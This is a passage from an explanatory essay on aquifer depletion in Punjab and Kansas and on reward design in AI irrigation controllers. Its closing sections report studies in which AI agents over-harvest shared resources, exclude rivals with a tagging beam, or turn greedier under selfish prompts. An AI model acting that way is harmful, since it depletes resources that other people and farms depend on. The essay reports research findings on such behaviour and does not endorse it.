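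Farmers largely complied. *Tradeoffs between groundwater conservation and air pollution from agricultural fires* (Balwinder-Singh, McDonald and colleagues, 2019) used satellite images to estimate that farmers in the two states had planted 86% of the rice area by 28 June in the years before the law, and less than 40% afterwards. Farmers may have complied partly because an inspector can see a planted field from the road.

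It is less clear how much water the law saved. Balwinder-Singh and colleagues cite simulations in which it significantly reduces depletion. Kant and colleagues used satellite measurements of gravity, which reveal changes in the mass of underground water, to estimate that Punjab lost 1.29 cubic kilometres a year in 2002–2009, 1.28 in 2010–2013 and 1.32 in 2014–2017. These losses are much smaller than the overdraft in the official accounts, so the trend is more informative than the level. Measurements in wells show a larger improvement up to 2013, followed by a faster decline than before. Rainfall was better after 2010, which makes the brief improvement weaker evidence that the law worked and the later decline more worrying.

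Both findings could be true. The law restricts when rice can be planted but doesn't limit the volume of water used, unlike the allocations that some Kansas farmers later adopted. Rice planted later may need less groundwater per field, but total use can still rise if farmers plant more fields. The rice area in the two states grew by 10% after the law.

The law also had a harmful effect that its drafters probably didn't foresee. Farmers need to clear the rice straw quickly to sow wheat on time, and the quickest way is to burn it, which is illegal but common. After the law, the average harvest came eight days later. The peak of the burning moved from about 24 October to about 4 November and rose from 490 fires a day to 681, an increase of 39%. Delhi lies downwind, and by November the air there is colder and the wind weaker, so smoke lingers. Balwinder-Singh and colleagues found that November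 levels of fine particles in the city were 29% higher after the law than before it.

A before-and-after comparison like this can't prove that the law was responsible, particularly when farmers were also growing more rice. Agarwala and Bhattacharjee addressed part of this problem by comparing border areas of Punjab and Haryana with areas just across the border in states without the law. They found that the law delayed and increased the burning. Harvard SEAS's *How a policy to address a groundwater shortage inadvertently increase air pollution* describes how Tianjia Liu and colleagues used a model of smoke movement to isolate the effect of timing. They estimate that without the delay, cities near and downwind of the fires would have had 11 to 21% less smoke pollution between 2008 and 2019.

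This is fairly strong evidence that the law made the smog worse, although the law is far from the only cause. ThePrint reported that India's Supreme Court has advised Punjab to reconsider it. The law changed only the planting date and left farmers with the same reasons to grow as much rice and wheat as possible. They made up the lost days by burning stubble, which shifted some of the harm from people who share the aquifer to people who breathe the smoke.

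Liu suggests letting districts that use less groundwater, such as those in western Punjab, plant earlier. Other proposals include rice varieties that ripen faster and the Happy Seeder, a machine that sows wheat through the straw so farmers don't have to burn it. Each eases the conflict between saving groundwater and keeping the air clean, but growing rice would still pay just as well.

### Paying farmers for electricity they don't use

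In June 2018 Punjab began Paani Bachao, Paise Kamao ("save water, earn money"), a scheme that does change what pumping costs. Farmers who volunteer get a meter and a monthly electricity entitlement based on the size of their pump's motor. The state pays them 4 rupees for each kilowatt-hour of the entitlement they don't use. Farmers who exceed it pay nothing.

Below the entitlement, a farmer who uses one more unit of electricity to run the pump gives up 4 rupees, which should matter as much as a bill of 4 rupees would. Above the entitlement, electricity is free again. Raghuveer Singh, who rents 12 acres, told ThePrint that he hadn't joined because he had so much land to water that he couldn't save any electricity.

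The payment of 4 rupees a unit is also low. MicroSave puts the unsubsidised cost of an average tubewell's electricity at about 50,000 rupees a year for 9,600 units, or 5.2 rupees a unit. The payment therefore makes the farm account for most of its own pumping bill. In the ten-farm example, that would turn a yield maximiser into something close to a profit maximiser, which would still ignore the cost to its neighbours.

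Mitra, Balasubramanya and Brouwer (2023), in *Can cash incentives modify groundwater pumping behaviors?*, evaluated the pilot. They compared the irrigation hours that enrolled and non-enrolled farmers reported, correcting statistically for the farmers' choice of whether to enrol. They also compared electricity use on the pilot's feeders, the power lines that each serve a group of farms, with use on a weighted combination of other feeders chosen to resemble them. Their results suggest that the scheme can cut electricity use and irrigation hours by 7.5% to 30% without reducing rice yields.

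If yields really didn't fall, much of the water farmers stopped pumping had not been helping the crop. An official at the state power company told ThePrint that farmers used to leave their motors running. But the pilot also gave them eight hours of uninterrupted daytime power instead of the usual mix of day and night supply. A farmer who no longer has to leave the pump on overnight may waste less water even without a payment, and the study can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the daytime supply.

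MicroSave reports that some farmers with several pumps enrolled one, used it as little as possible and irrigated with the others, so they could earn money without saving any water. The comparison between feeders is a useful check on this, because if all of a family's pumps are on the same feeder, shifting work between them leaves the feeder's total unchanged.

A randomised trial would give firmer evidence. Ryan and Sudarshan registered one in 2019, planning to offer the scheme on half of 400 feeders, chosen by lottery. J-PAL's page on the trial gives 300 feeders and lists the results as forthcoming. The closest randomised evidence is from Gujarat, where the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2025) reports that similar payments cut pumping by 24%. Farmers there earned 50 or 100 rupees for each hour of pumping they saved below a benchmark. For most of them this was more than Punjab's rate would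 have paid, so Punjab might need to pay more to get the same result.

The bigger problem in Punjab is low enrolment. About 30% of the 940 farmers eligible for the pilot enrolled in the first year. In June 2019 the state extended the scheme to another 250 feeders with about 52,000 farmers, according to UN ESCWA's *Innovative Electricity-Groundwater*. By October 2021 the scheme had 2,430 participants, or 4.69% of those eligible.

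The power savings were tiny for the state as a whole, though ThePrint describes them as massive. In 2020–21 participants saved 4.9 million units. Punjab's 1.35 million farm connections, at 9,600 units each, use about 13 billion, so the scheme saved roughly 0.04%. Even that figure may overstate the savings, because the state measures them against each farmer's entitlement rather than their previous use. A farmer who had always pumped little could therefore enrol and be paid without changing anything.

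MicroSave's *Optimizing groundwater usage through DBT in electricity* (2021) gives several reasons for the low enrolment. Only the registered owner of a connection could join, which excluded tenants, who farm nearly a quarter of the land. Many farmers had never had a meter and suspected that installing one would lead to bills. Their unions also told them not to join. The power company blamed the pandemic instead. Payments also arrived late, and some participants told ThePrint in 2021 that they had received nothing for six months or more.

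One of them, Taranjit Singh, thought the state should charge for electricity because farmers would use it more sensibly once they got "fat bills". He also expected farmers to keep growing wheat and rice as long as only those crops had a guaranteed price.

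## Why did more efficient irrigation fail to save the Ogallala?

Unlike farmers in Punjab, irrigators in western Kansas pay for the energy they use to pump water. Nearly all have meters, and state law caps how much each may pump in a year. Their water table has still fallen for decades. Kansas tried to slow the decline by subsidising sprinklers that lose less water, but it is doubtful that this left more water in the ground.

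### A large stock with little recharge

These farms draw on the Ogallala, the largest part of the High Plains Aquifer, though people often use the two names interchangeably. The High Plains Aquifer lies under parts of South Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska, Colorado, Kansas, Oklahoma, New Mexico and Texas. *Complex water management in modern agriculture* (Smidt, Haacker and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the aquifer held 3,750 cubic kilometres of water in 2012, slightly more than Lake Huron, and had lost about 410 cubic kilometres by then.

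The loss of a tenth of the stock is more serious than it sounds, because nearly four-fifths of the remaining water is in the northern part, where recharge is also highest, and less than 5% is in the southern part.

Farmers began pumping on a large scale around 1950. The irrigated area of the Great Plains has since grown to more than 9 million hectares, according to Evett, Colaizzi and colleagues in *Past, Present, and Future of Irrigation on the U.S. Great Plains*. In the three Kansas districts above the Ogallala, pumping averages 1.5 to 3.9 inches of water a year across each district's whole area, according to Whittemore, Butler and Wilson (2023) in *2023 Status of the High Plains Aquifer in Kansas*. The usual estimate of recharge from rain is about half an inch a year.

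State crews measure about 1,400 Kansas wells every winter. The yearly changes below come from the Kansas Geological Survey's *Groundwater levels in the Kansas High Plains aquifer see first overall increase*, published in April 2026. The long-term figure for Equus Beds comes instead from Whittemore and colleagues and ends in 2022. The last column uses their data to show how much of the water-bearing layer had drained by 2021–2023.

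| District | Average change per year, 1996–2025 (feet) | Change in 2025 (feet) | Thickness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | −1.66 | −0.62 | 45% |
| West-central | −0.53 | +0.18 | 61% |
| Northwest | −0.49 | −0.21 | 25% |
| Big Bend | −0.14 | +1.50 | about 5% |
| Equus Beds | about 0 | +2.48 | about 7% |
| All five regions | −0.57 | +0.2 | |

The overall rise in 2025 was the first since 2019, and it came largely from rain. Buchanan (2026) explains in *Assessing the water woes of western Kansas* that the rain helped there mostly by letting farmers irrigate less. Buchanan, a former director of the survey, helps measure a well near Goodland where the water was 95 feet down in 1966 and 157 feet down in January 2026. The water level in that well fell by more than a foot in the wet year.

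But groundwater levels fell in other states. HPWD's *2026 Water Level Measurements are Complete* (2026) reports an average decline of 0.57 feet in a Texas groundwater district. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Following persistent drought conditions, groundwater-levels continue to decline in Nebraska* (2026) reports an average decline of 0.29 feet across Nebraska between spring 2024 and spring 2025.

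Kansas could halt the decline with smaller cuts in pumping than the recharge figure suggests. Whittemore and colleagues estimate that pumping 18% less in the northwest, 25% less in the southwest and 32% less in the west-central district would hold levels steady for up to a few decades. These cuts would be enough for now because water is still draining down from sediment that earlier pumping left above the water table. As that inflow shrinks, farmers will probably have to cut further.

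### Rights to more water than comes back

Kite and Hardy report in *‘Time for a reckoning.’ Kansas farmers brace for water cuts to save* that between the 1950s and the 1970s, Kansas granted farmers rights to pump more water each year than rain returns. Some of the depletion was intended under a state policy of "planned depletion". The Kansas Water Authority voted only in December 2022 to declare that this policy no longer served the state's interest.

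A Kansas water right sets a fixed quantity for each year, and any allowance the farmer hasn't used by 31 December expires. The economist Micah Cameron-Harp writes in *Does Flexibility Save Water?* that, under the annual cap, a unit left in the ground is therefore worth "exactly zero" to its owner. Farmers may also worry that a record of low use will count against them later. Both are reasons to irrigate in September even when the crop doesn't need the water.

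This "use it or lose it" problem can't be making every farmer pump the full limit, though, because the average right in Cameron-Harp's data allows 376 acre-feet a year and its holder uses 167. (An acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep, or about 1,233 cubic metres.) But it does seem to affect some farmers. Since 2012 Kansas has let them swap five yearly limits for one five-year budget, so that water saved in a wet year is available in a dry one. Cameron-Harp compared 753 groups of water rights that joined with similar groups in the same districts that didn't. Farmers in the groups that joined pumped about 12.5% less, mainly by putting less water on each acre, although nothing required them to cut.

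The farmers were volunteers and may have been thriftier to begin with. But they saved the most water in years when rain reduced the need for irrigation, and a naturally thrifty farmer would presumably save water every year.

### The nozzle subsidy

Many Kansas farms irrigate with a centre pivot, a long arm of sprinklers that rotates around a fixed point. Dropped nozzles hang from the arm, just above the crop, so less water evaporates or blows away. From the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, public programmes paid up to 75% of the cost of such upgrades.

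Engineers define irrigation efficiency as the share of applied water that benefits the crop. It is about 70% when water runs down furrows from one edge of the field (flood irrigation), 85% with an ordinary centre pivot and 90% with dropped nozzles. A farm that switched from flooding to dropped nozzles could grow the same crop with 22% less water, which is close to the cut that would steady the water table in much of western Kansas. Switching from an ordinary pivot to dropped nozzles, the more common change in these years, would save about 6%.

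*Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?* (Pfeiffer and Lin, 2010) examines what farmers did, using Kansas records for about 20,000 wells a year from 1996 to 2005. The records show how much water each well pumped, through what equipment and onto which crops.

For the same crops on the same acreage, wells with dropped nozzles pumped 11 acre-feet a year less than wells used for flooding. Wells with ordinary pivots pumped 15 less, so the nozzles saved no more water than an ordinary pivot. But farms with either kind of pivot also planted about 26 more acres of maize per well. When Pfeiffer and Lin included such changes in crops, wells with dropped nozzles pumped 8 acre-feet a year more than wells used for flooding. The average for all wells was 129.

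The nozzles may not have caused the extra pumping, since a farmer who already planned to grow maize might have bought them for that purpose. To separate the two explanations, Pfeiffer and Lin used the amount of subsidy each county received. If the subsidy affected pumping only by getting farmers to change their nozzles, then any change in pumping that tracks the subsidy must be due to the nozzles. They concluded that raising the share of land under dropped nozzles by 1%, or about 3,300 acres in an average county, increased pumping by 1.7%.

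The size of this estimate is hard to believe. They translate it into 8,800 acre-feet for an average county, but the average county pumped about 69,000 acre-feet, and 1.7% of that is less than 1,200. Spread over 3,300 acres, 8,800 acre-feet would be 2.7 acre-feet per acre, three times what the average irrigated acre received in total. The assumption about the money could also be wrong, for example if more of it went to counties where farmers were already switching to crops that need more water.

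In the published version, *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?* (2014), Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell keep the main conclusion that pumping rose, partly because farmers changed crops.

### Where the saved water went

A more efficient sprinkler makes each gallon pumped more valuable, because more of it reaches the crop while the farmer pays the same to lift it. Some uses of water that once lost money therefore become profitable. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect for coal in 1865. It is called a rebound when the extra use offsets only part of the saving, and Jevons's paradox when the extra use exceeds the saving.

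According to Lin (2013), in *Paradox on the Plains*, many Kansas farmers used the saved water to irrigate poorer soils or to grow maize, alfalfa and soybeans, which need more water. The switch in crops probably mattered more than the use of new land from 1996 to 2005, because total irrigated acreage stayed about level. New land had mattered more when center pivots first arrived, since they work on sloping and sandy ground that farmers can't flood. Cameron-Harp notes that the number of pivots in one area of sandhills in western Kansas grew from 1,084 to 2,826 between 1972 and 1975.

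Water rights made the rebound easier. A farmer who saves water on one field still has the right to pump it and can use it on another.

Even when pumping falls, the aquifer may gain less than the reduction in pumping. Suppose a farm floods a field with 100 units of water, of which the crop uses 70, 10 evaporate and 20 sink back towards the aquifer. With equipment that is 90% efficient, the farm can pump 78 units, of which the crop uses 70 and 8 are lost to the air. Pumping falls by 22 units, but the aquifer's net loss falls by only 2, from 80 to 78. This matters most where farms give up flooding. Dropped nozzles mainly save water that a pivot would have lost to the air, so the aquifer benefits if the farmer leaves that water in the ground.

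### Did pumping rise, or just not fall much?

Li and Zhao (*Rebound Effects of New Irrigation Technologies*, 2018) also studied Kansas and found that pumping rose moderately after farmers adopted a similar low-pressure system. About half of the increase came from farmers irrigating more land and growing crops that need more water. The rebound was generally larger for farmers with larger water rights, which makes sense because a farmer already at the limit can't legally pump more.

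*Growing farms and groundwater depletion in the Kansas High Plains* finds that doubling a farm's irrigated land cuts pumping by 2–5% if its equipment stays the same, but larger farms tend to use different equipment, and pumping ends up slightly higher.

Cameron-Harp and Hendricks (2025) present the main challenge to these results in *Efficiency and Water Use*. They argue that a standard statistical method gets the direction of the effect wrong when farms switch equipment in different years and keep adjusting afterwards. Suppose one farm switched last year and its pumping falls by another 10 units this year. Its neighbour switches this year and pumps 5 units less. If the method uses the first farm to estimate how the neighbour's pumping would have changed without a switch, the switch appears to have increased the neighbour's pumping by 5 units, even though both farms saved water. Using a method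 designed for this situation, Cameron-Harp and Hendricks find no significant evidence that efficient equipment increased pumping.

Picciotto (2025), in *A Clean SWEEP?*, takes this to mean that both earlier Kansas estimates may be biased. The paper studies a California programme that has awarded more than $123 million for efficient irrigation. The programme had more applicants than money, so Picciotto could compare farms that got a grant with similar farms that were turned down. On average, the grants changed neither crops nor water use. Farms that installed micro-irrigation, which delivers water close to the roots, used less water, but farms that spent the money on other equipment used more, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

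So it is now in real doubt whether efficient nozzles made Kansas farmers pump more, but it is much safer to say that subsidising them isn't enough to protect an aquifer. Cameron-Harp still argues that such a subsidy conserves water only if something also limits total water use. Golden, Guerrero and colleagues (2025) write more bluntly in *Is Irrigation Water Use Efficiency Important* that better efficiency "by itself, does not work".

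Total pumping in the three western districts fell between 1996 and 2022, by 14% in the northwest, 19% in the southwest and 49% in the west-central district. Much of the drop in the southwest and west-central districts came from farmers irrigating less land. The west-central district has also lost the largest share of its aquifer, and water use fell there partly because farmers in some areas now struggle to pump enough for a crop.

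### Yield per unit of water is also a proxy

Smidt and colleagues report that yield per unit of water used, often called water productivity, rose on the High Plains while groundwater kept falling at an unsustainable rate across large areas. An engineer who knows that yield is a bad reward might try water productivity instead, because it rises when a farm wastes less.

The ten-farm example shows how both can happen. Ten profit maximisers with their old equipment pump 57.1 units in total. Every farm then gets equipment that delivers 25% more water to the crop per unit pumped. We assume that the old losses went into the air, so recharge stays at 40. The farms could now grow the same crop with 45.7 units, but they pump 56.3 because each pumped unit is worth more.

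Now suppose the farms can switch to a thirstier crop. This crop is worth 15x − x²/2 instead of 12x − x²/2, where x is the water that reaches it, but it costs an extra 22 in seed and fertiliser. With the old equipment no farm gains by switching, but with the new equipment every farm does, whatever the others choose.

| | Total pumped | Overdraft | Crop per farm | Crop per unit of water | Payoff per farm |
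|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old equipment | 57.1 | 17.1 | 52.2 | 9.1 | 19.6 |
| New equipment, same crop | 56.3 | 16.3 | 59.7 | 10.6 | 28.0 |
| New equipment, thirstier crop | 70.4 | 30.4 | 93.3 | 13.2 | 21.7 |

Crop per unit of water rises by 45% from the first row to the last, and overdraft rises by 78%. The switch also costs the farmers money, since each would earn 28.0 if all ten had kept the old crop. With the new equipment, the farms would do best together by keeping that crop and pumping 42.1 units. The gap between what they pump and the joint optimum has therefore grown from 17 units to 28. Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz (2025) make a similar point about India in *Climate Maladaptation and the Commons*, using a model in which subsidies for efficient irrigation can push pumping further from the social optimum.

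These farms were maximising profit, not crop per unit of water. An agent rewarded directly for crop per unit of water would pump as little as possible, because the first unit of water always adds the most to the crop, and the farm would have almost no harvest. Its owner would have to require a minimum harvest. If that minimum stayed at the old level of 52.2, ten such agents with the new equipment would pump 45.7 units in total, a saving of 20%. But the owner has good reason to raise the minimum, because water now goes further. At a harvest of 70 per farm, which the original crop can nearly reach, the agents would pump 80 units and still get more crop from each unit than the old equipment gave at that harvest.

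A limit on total pumping would change this. If each farm could pump only 4 units of water, the new equipment would raise each farm's harvest of the original crop from 40 to 47.5, and total pumping across all farms would stay at 40 units.

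## What are AI irrigation systems rewarded for?

Researchers who build AI irrigation systems usually subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of water used, so few of these systems maximise yield alone. The penalty mostly reflects the cost of running a pump or the needs of one field. None of the five systems compared below observes the water table.

### Wheat and the cost of pumping

Saikai, Peake and Chenu (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback*, trained an agent to irrigate simulated wheat at Goondiwindi, Australia. Each day the agent observes the crop's growth stage and leaf area, the water in five layers of soil, and the season's rain and irrigation so far. It then applies 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 mm of water. Its reward for the season, in Australian dollars per hectare, is

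reward = 0.25 × yield in kg − 0.60 × irrigation in mm

The 0.25 is the price of wheat per kilogram, and the 0.60 is the energy cost per millimetre of pumping water from a nearby river through sprinklers. At these prices, another millimetre of water covers its energy cost if it adds just 2.4 kg of wheat.

The agent trained on 20,000 simulated seasons with weather from 1981 to 2010. In the ten years after 2010, it earned 2% to 17% more than the common local rule of refilling the soil once half the available water is gone. The paper gives water totals only for the agent, so it is unclear whether the agent used more or less water than the rule.

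This agent roughly maximises profit, and its water price is the same every year. It applied 32 mm in 1998, when 537 mm of rain fell, and 502 mm in 2019, when 39 mm fell. Irrigating more in dry years makes sense for one farm, but the neighbours' crops also need more water in those years, when rivers and aquifers receive the least. Saikai and colleagues state that they assumed unlimited water. They suggest that a grower with a fixed allowance could let the agent observe how much of it is left.

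### Almonds and soil moisture

Ding and Du (2023), in *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field*, tested an agent called DRLIC on real trees. It observes soil moisture, today's weather, tomorrow's forecast and the month, and decides each night how much water each sprinkler applies. The reward depends on two moisture levels. Above F, the soil holds more water than the roots can use, and below M the tree suffers. If V is the water in the soil and a is the irrigation, both in inches, the daily penalty is:

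| Soil | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Too wet (V above F) | 3(V − F) + 8a |
| Healthy | 3a |
| Too dry (V below M) | 10(M − V) + a |

The reward is minus the sum of these penalties over all the sprinklers. An inch of water adds 8 to the penalty when the soil is too wet but only 1 when it is too dry. Ding and Du chose these weights, which aren't prices, by trying many combinations and keeping the one that gave the best reward in training. This method is circular, because smaller penalties raise the reward even if the agent behaves the same way.

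Training in a real orchard would have taken 384 years, so Ding and Du used a simulator calibrated on two months of soil readings. The trained agent then watered two young almond trees for 15 days, while a standard controller, which replaces the water lost since the last irrigation, watered two others. The agent used 9.52% less water. The trial was tiny, but a simulation of a whole season gave a similar saving.

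Ding and Du also estimated that the equipment would pay for itself in half a month on a 60-acre orchard, assuming that the orchard uses only groundwater and that the groundwater is always available.

### Cotton and a budget for one field

*NDRL* (Xu and He, 2025) divides the job of watering and fertilising simulated cotton in Xinjiang, in north-western China, between two agents. A "parent" agent chooses rough amounts of water and nitrogen for two of the season's 12 dates at a time, and a "child" agent adjusts them. The child observes the date, the leaf area and whether the crop is short of water or nitrogen.

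The parent's reward is:

- −5,370 if total irrigation reaches 537 mm or total nitrogen reaches 250 kg per hectare
- 0 if both are within budget but the child's adjustments haven't improved the yield
- otherwise, the highest value the child expects from its next action

The child agent's reward is the yield, plus a fixed amount for a sensible dose or minus a fixed amount for a wasteful one. When the crop is short of both water and nitrogen, the agent gets a bonus for an above-average dose and a penalty for a below-average one.

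The agents stayed within the water budget, using 501 mm in the 2023 simulation and 488 mm in 2024. But in 2024 they applied 264 kg of nitrogen, 14 kg over the limit. Xu and He don't explain the excess, but it may have occurred because only the parent's reward includes the budgets, while the child makes the final decision on each dose. Unlike a locked valve, a penalty in the reward can't stop an agent from exceeding a budget.

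Xu and He report yields 4.7% above the next best method in both 2023 and 2024. The yields they list match this for 2023 but show a gain of only 1.4% for 2024.

The 537 mm budget is for one field. It equals the amount of water the control plots received in a field experiment and has no stated connection to groundwater recharge.

### Systems built on language models

Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, put a team of LLM agents in charge of simulated wheat for 241 days. The agents observe 15 measurements of weather, soil, nutrients and growth, and each day they can apply one dose of water or fertiliser, or do nothing. The stated aim is to maximise

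expected yield − λ × expected resource use

where λ sets how much resource use matters. The paper gives no value for it. The LLM agents had no training for this task. Kaushik and colleagues compared them with an agent that they had trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, called WOFOSTGym. By default, according to *WOFOSTGym* (2025), its positive reward depends on yield alone.

| | Irrigation (cm) | Yield (kg per hectare) | Simulator's reward |
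|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions, trained agent | 141 | 5,976 | 340,724 |
| Familiar conditions, LLM agents | 21 | 4,152 | 216,390 |
| New place and weather, trained agent | 113 | 110 | 4,798 |
| New place and weather, LLM agents | 28.5 | 6,519 | 453,956 |

Under familiar conditions, the trained agent used almost seven times as much water as the LLM agents and still got the higher reward, as one would expect from an agent that maximises yield and is not charged for water. In the new location, it applied more than a metre of water and harvested almost nothing, which is a failure of training more than of the reward.

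The LLM agents' restraint is encouraging, but it doesn't show that language models conserve shared water without being told to. Their task included avoiding unnecessary resource use, and the simulation had no neighbours.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, give a language model much less freedom. It reads the soil moisture, crop stage and forecast, and proposes a daily dose. A simulator predicts the effect, and the model may revise its proposal up to three times. Ordinary software then chooses the dose with the lowest predicted cost from a range around the proposal and caps it at what the soil can hold. The season's cost is

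C = w₁ × irrigation + w₂ × water shortage in the soil + w₃ × runoff + w₄ × drainage below the roots

The paper doesn't give the four weights. In a replay of field records from Michigan, Texas and Colorado, Mímir scored 101 on this cost function, where lower is better, against 791 for the farmers' actual schedules. It also applied 51% less water, an average of 2.58 mm compared with the farmers' 5.32 mm. Both averages are far too small to be a season's irrigation, and the paper doesn't specify what period they cover.

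Liu and colleagues also replayed a version of DRLIC, which used the least water of the controllers they tested (0.35 mm) but had the worst cost (924). A controller can look very efficient by giving the crop too little water.

The drainage term in the reward may help the farm more than the aquifer, because some of the water that no longer drains away would have returned to the aquifer. The same happens when a farm gives up flood irrigation.

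### The five systems compared

| System | Observes | Controls | Result on its own measure | What the water term reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saikai and colleagues, wheat, simulated | Crop, soil water, rain and irrigation so far | 0–40 mm a day | Profit 2–17% above a local rule | A price: energy for pumping |
| Ding and Du, almonds, real trees | Soil water, weather, forecast, month | Nightly dose per sprinkler | 9.52% less water than a standard controller | Tuned weights that vary with soil moisture |
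| Xu and He, cotton, simulated | Date, leaf area, water and nitrogen stress | Water and nitrogen on 12 dates | Yield 4.7% (2023) and 1.4% (2024) above the next best method | A field budget of 537 mm |
| Kaushik and colleagues, wheat, simulated | 15 measurements of weather, soil, nutrients and growth | One dose of water or fertiliser a day | Familiar conditions: 69% of the trained agent's yield with 15% of its water | A general resource cost of unstated size |
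| Liu and colleagues, several crops, replayed records | Soil water, crop stage, weather | A proposed daily dose | Cost of 101, against 791 for past schedules | A weight of unstated size |

Other recent schedulers have similar objectives. *Graph-Based Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Benders Decomposition* (2025) describes one for a centre pivot that keeps soil moisture in a healthy range while minimising the total cost of irrigation, made up of a cost per unit of water and a fixed cost for each irrigation.

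### When is a water price high enough?

A water price makes an agent's reward account for scarcity only if the price reflects how scarce the water is. Suppose every agent in the ten-farm example has a fixed water price in its reward, as the wheat agent does. The designers set the price at 4, the cost of lifting a unit when the farms pump 40 units in total. Each agent pumps 8 units, the point at which another unit would add only 4 to the crop. Together the farms pump 80 units, twice the recharge, which raises the real cost of lifting to 8 per unit and reduces every farm's payoff to zero.

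A fixed price of 8 per unit would have kept each farm at 4 units. At that level of pumping, lifting a unit costs 4, and each extra unit also adds 4 to the ten farms' combined bills.

Savings on each field don't guarantee savings for the basin. Ding and Du calculate that DRLIC could save 19.94 billion gallons a year across California's almond orchards, but this assumes the orchards stay the same size. If each tree used 9.52% less water, a grower who planted 10.5% more trees would use as much water as before. Kansas farmers had similar options after they bought more efficient nozzles. Saikai and colleagues note that where water is restricted, a farm often earns more by lightly irrigating a large area than by fully irrigating a small one, so farmers may well use the saved water to irrigate more land. A budget of 537 mm per field wouldn't prevent that, because it doesn't limit the number of fields.

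A reward would need some measure of the aquifer to respond directly to scarcity. WOFOSTGym lets designers base the reward on anything in the simulated state, but the 15 measurements that Kaushik and colleagues used don't include groundwater level. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026) describes two models that forecast the level in observation wells under different amounts of pumping. For one well, both models predicted that pumping could rise by 20% without the level falling below a threshold based on past levels. But 20% was the largest increase tested, and a threshold based on years of decline could be too low. Neither model controls any pumps.

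### Several controllers on one water supply

Irrigation researchers often use the term "multi-agent" for systems that manage a single farm. In *A semi-centralized multi-agent RL framework for efficient irrigation scheduling* (2024), the agents manage different zones of one field, and a coordinator decides each day whether to irrigate.

The incentives in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020) are closer to those of the ten farms. Several controllers draw water from one treatment plant, and each earns reward for the amount it supplies to its own sector. Two other papers simulate the water users themselves. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) models farmers along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, where water taken upstream is lost to those downstream. *Multi-Agent System for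 Groundwater Depletion Using Game Theory* (2016) models irrigators who deplete the Ogallala.

No study seems to have trained irrigation controllers for separate farms above one aquifer and tracked the water table. Most evidence on how learning agents treat a shared resource comes from simulated fisheries and similar games.

### How much do these systems control now?

The five AI irrigation systems in the comparison have had very little control over real irrigation. Only DRLIC opened real valves, and it did so for two trees over 15 days. The standard controller took over on two of those days, which were windy, because DRLIC's choice would have left the soil too dry. Kaushik and colleagues' agents ran a whole season without human help, but only in a simulator. Mímir's language model cannot operate a valve directly.

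In *Integrating Machine Learning Paradigms and Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control for Irrigation Scheduling*, Agyeman, Naouri and colleagues (2023) planned irrigation for a real 26.4-hectare field in Lethbridge, Canada, over two growing seasons. Their schedules used 6.4% to 22.8% less water than a traditional method and were predicted to give higher yields.

The same gap between simulation and practice exists elsewhere. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) cites two surveys of reinforcement learning in areas such as power grids, traffic and factories, and both found that real-world deployment remained a major challenge. Few people have applied reinforcement learning to crop management because mistakes are expensive and data are scarce, according to an earlier review cited in *Current applications and potential future directions of reinforcement learning-based Digital Twins* (Goldenits,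 Mallinger and colleagues, 2024).

Commercial systems may be more advanced than those in published research. Simple automation is common. Ding and Du describe the industry standard as controllers that replace evaporated water. These open valves without human approval, but they follow a fixed formula and don't learn from a reward.

No study described here traces an aquifer's decline to an AI controller. Water tables in Punjab and western Kansas were falling decades before any of these systems existed.

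## What do AI agents do when they share a resource?

Most of the evidence comes from games in which researchers set how fast a resource regrows and record every withdrawal. Groups of AI agents have usually taken too much, though in one recent experiment they left capacity unused.

In the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, agents could use a beam to remove one another for 25 steps, which helped the apples grow back because fewer agents were picking at once. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. In another version, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. That agent kept the others out of part of the map and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest. On maps where walls made a patch easy to defend, the first agent to learn to keep the others out could take most of the apples for a long time.

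*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar test for LLM agents, called GovSim. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then find out what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month forever. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never made the resource last the full 12 months. The best model, GPT-4o, made it last in 53% of its runs. A 2025 replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results.

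### Selfish and collective instructions

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents. Asking a language model for every move would have been expensive, so they asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then had the same model turn it into a program. Half of the prompts asked for a collective strategy, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one, with words such as "opportunistic". For each of three games, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies.

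One of the games is about a common-pool resource and lasts 20 rounds. In each round an agent takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. If S′ is what remains after the round and k is the most the resource can hold, the next round starts with

S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k)

or with k, if that is smaller. When all agents take the restrained share of a full stock, they remove half of it and it grows back completely. When all of them take the double share, nothing is left and nothing ever grows back. The agents can't talk, and they learn only how many of them held back in the previous round.

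Willis and colleagues ran each program against every possible sequence of moves by three opponents over seven rounds. This table shows how often the programs chose the restrained share.

| Model | Collective instruction | Selfish instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 15% |

The instruction clearly matters, but a collective instruction to Gemini produced only slightly more restraint than a selfish one to Claude. (The percentages look low partly because many of the possible opponents are greedy, and a sensible strategy may stop holding back against them.)

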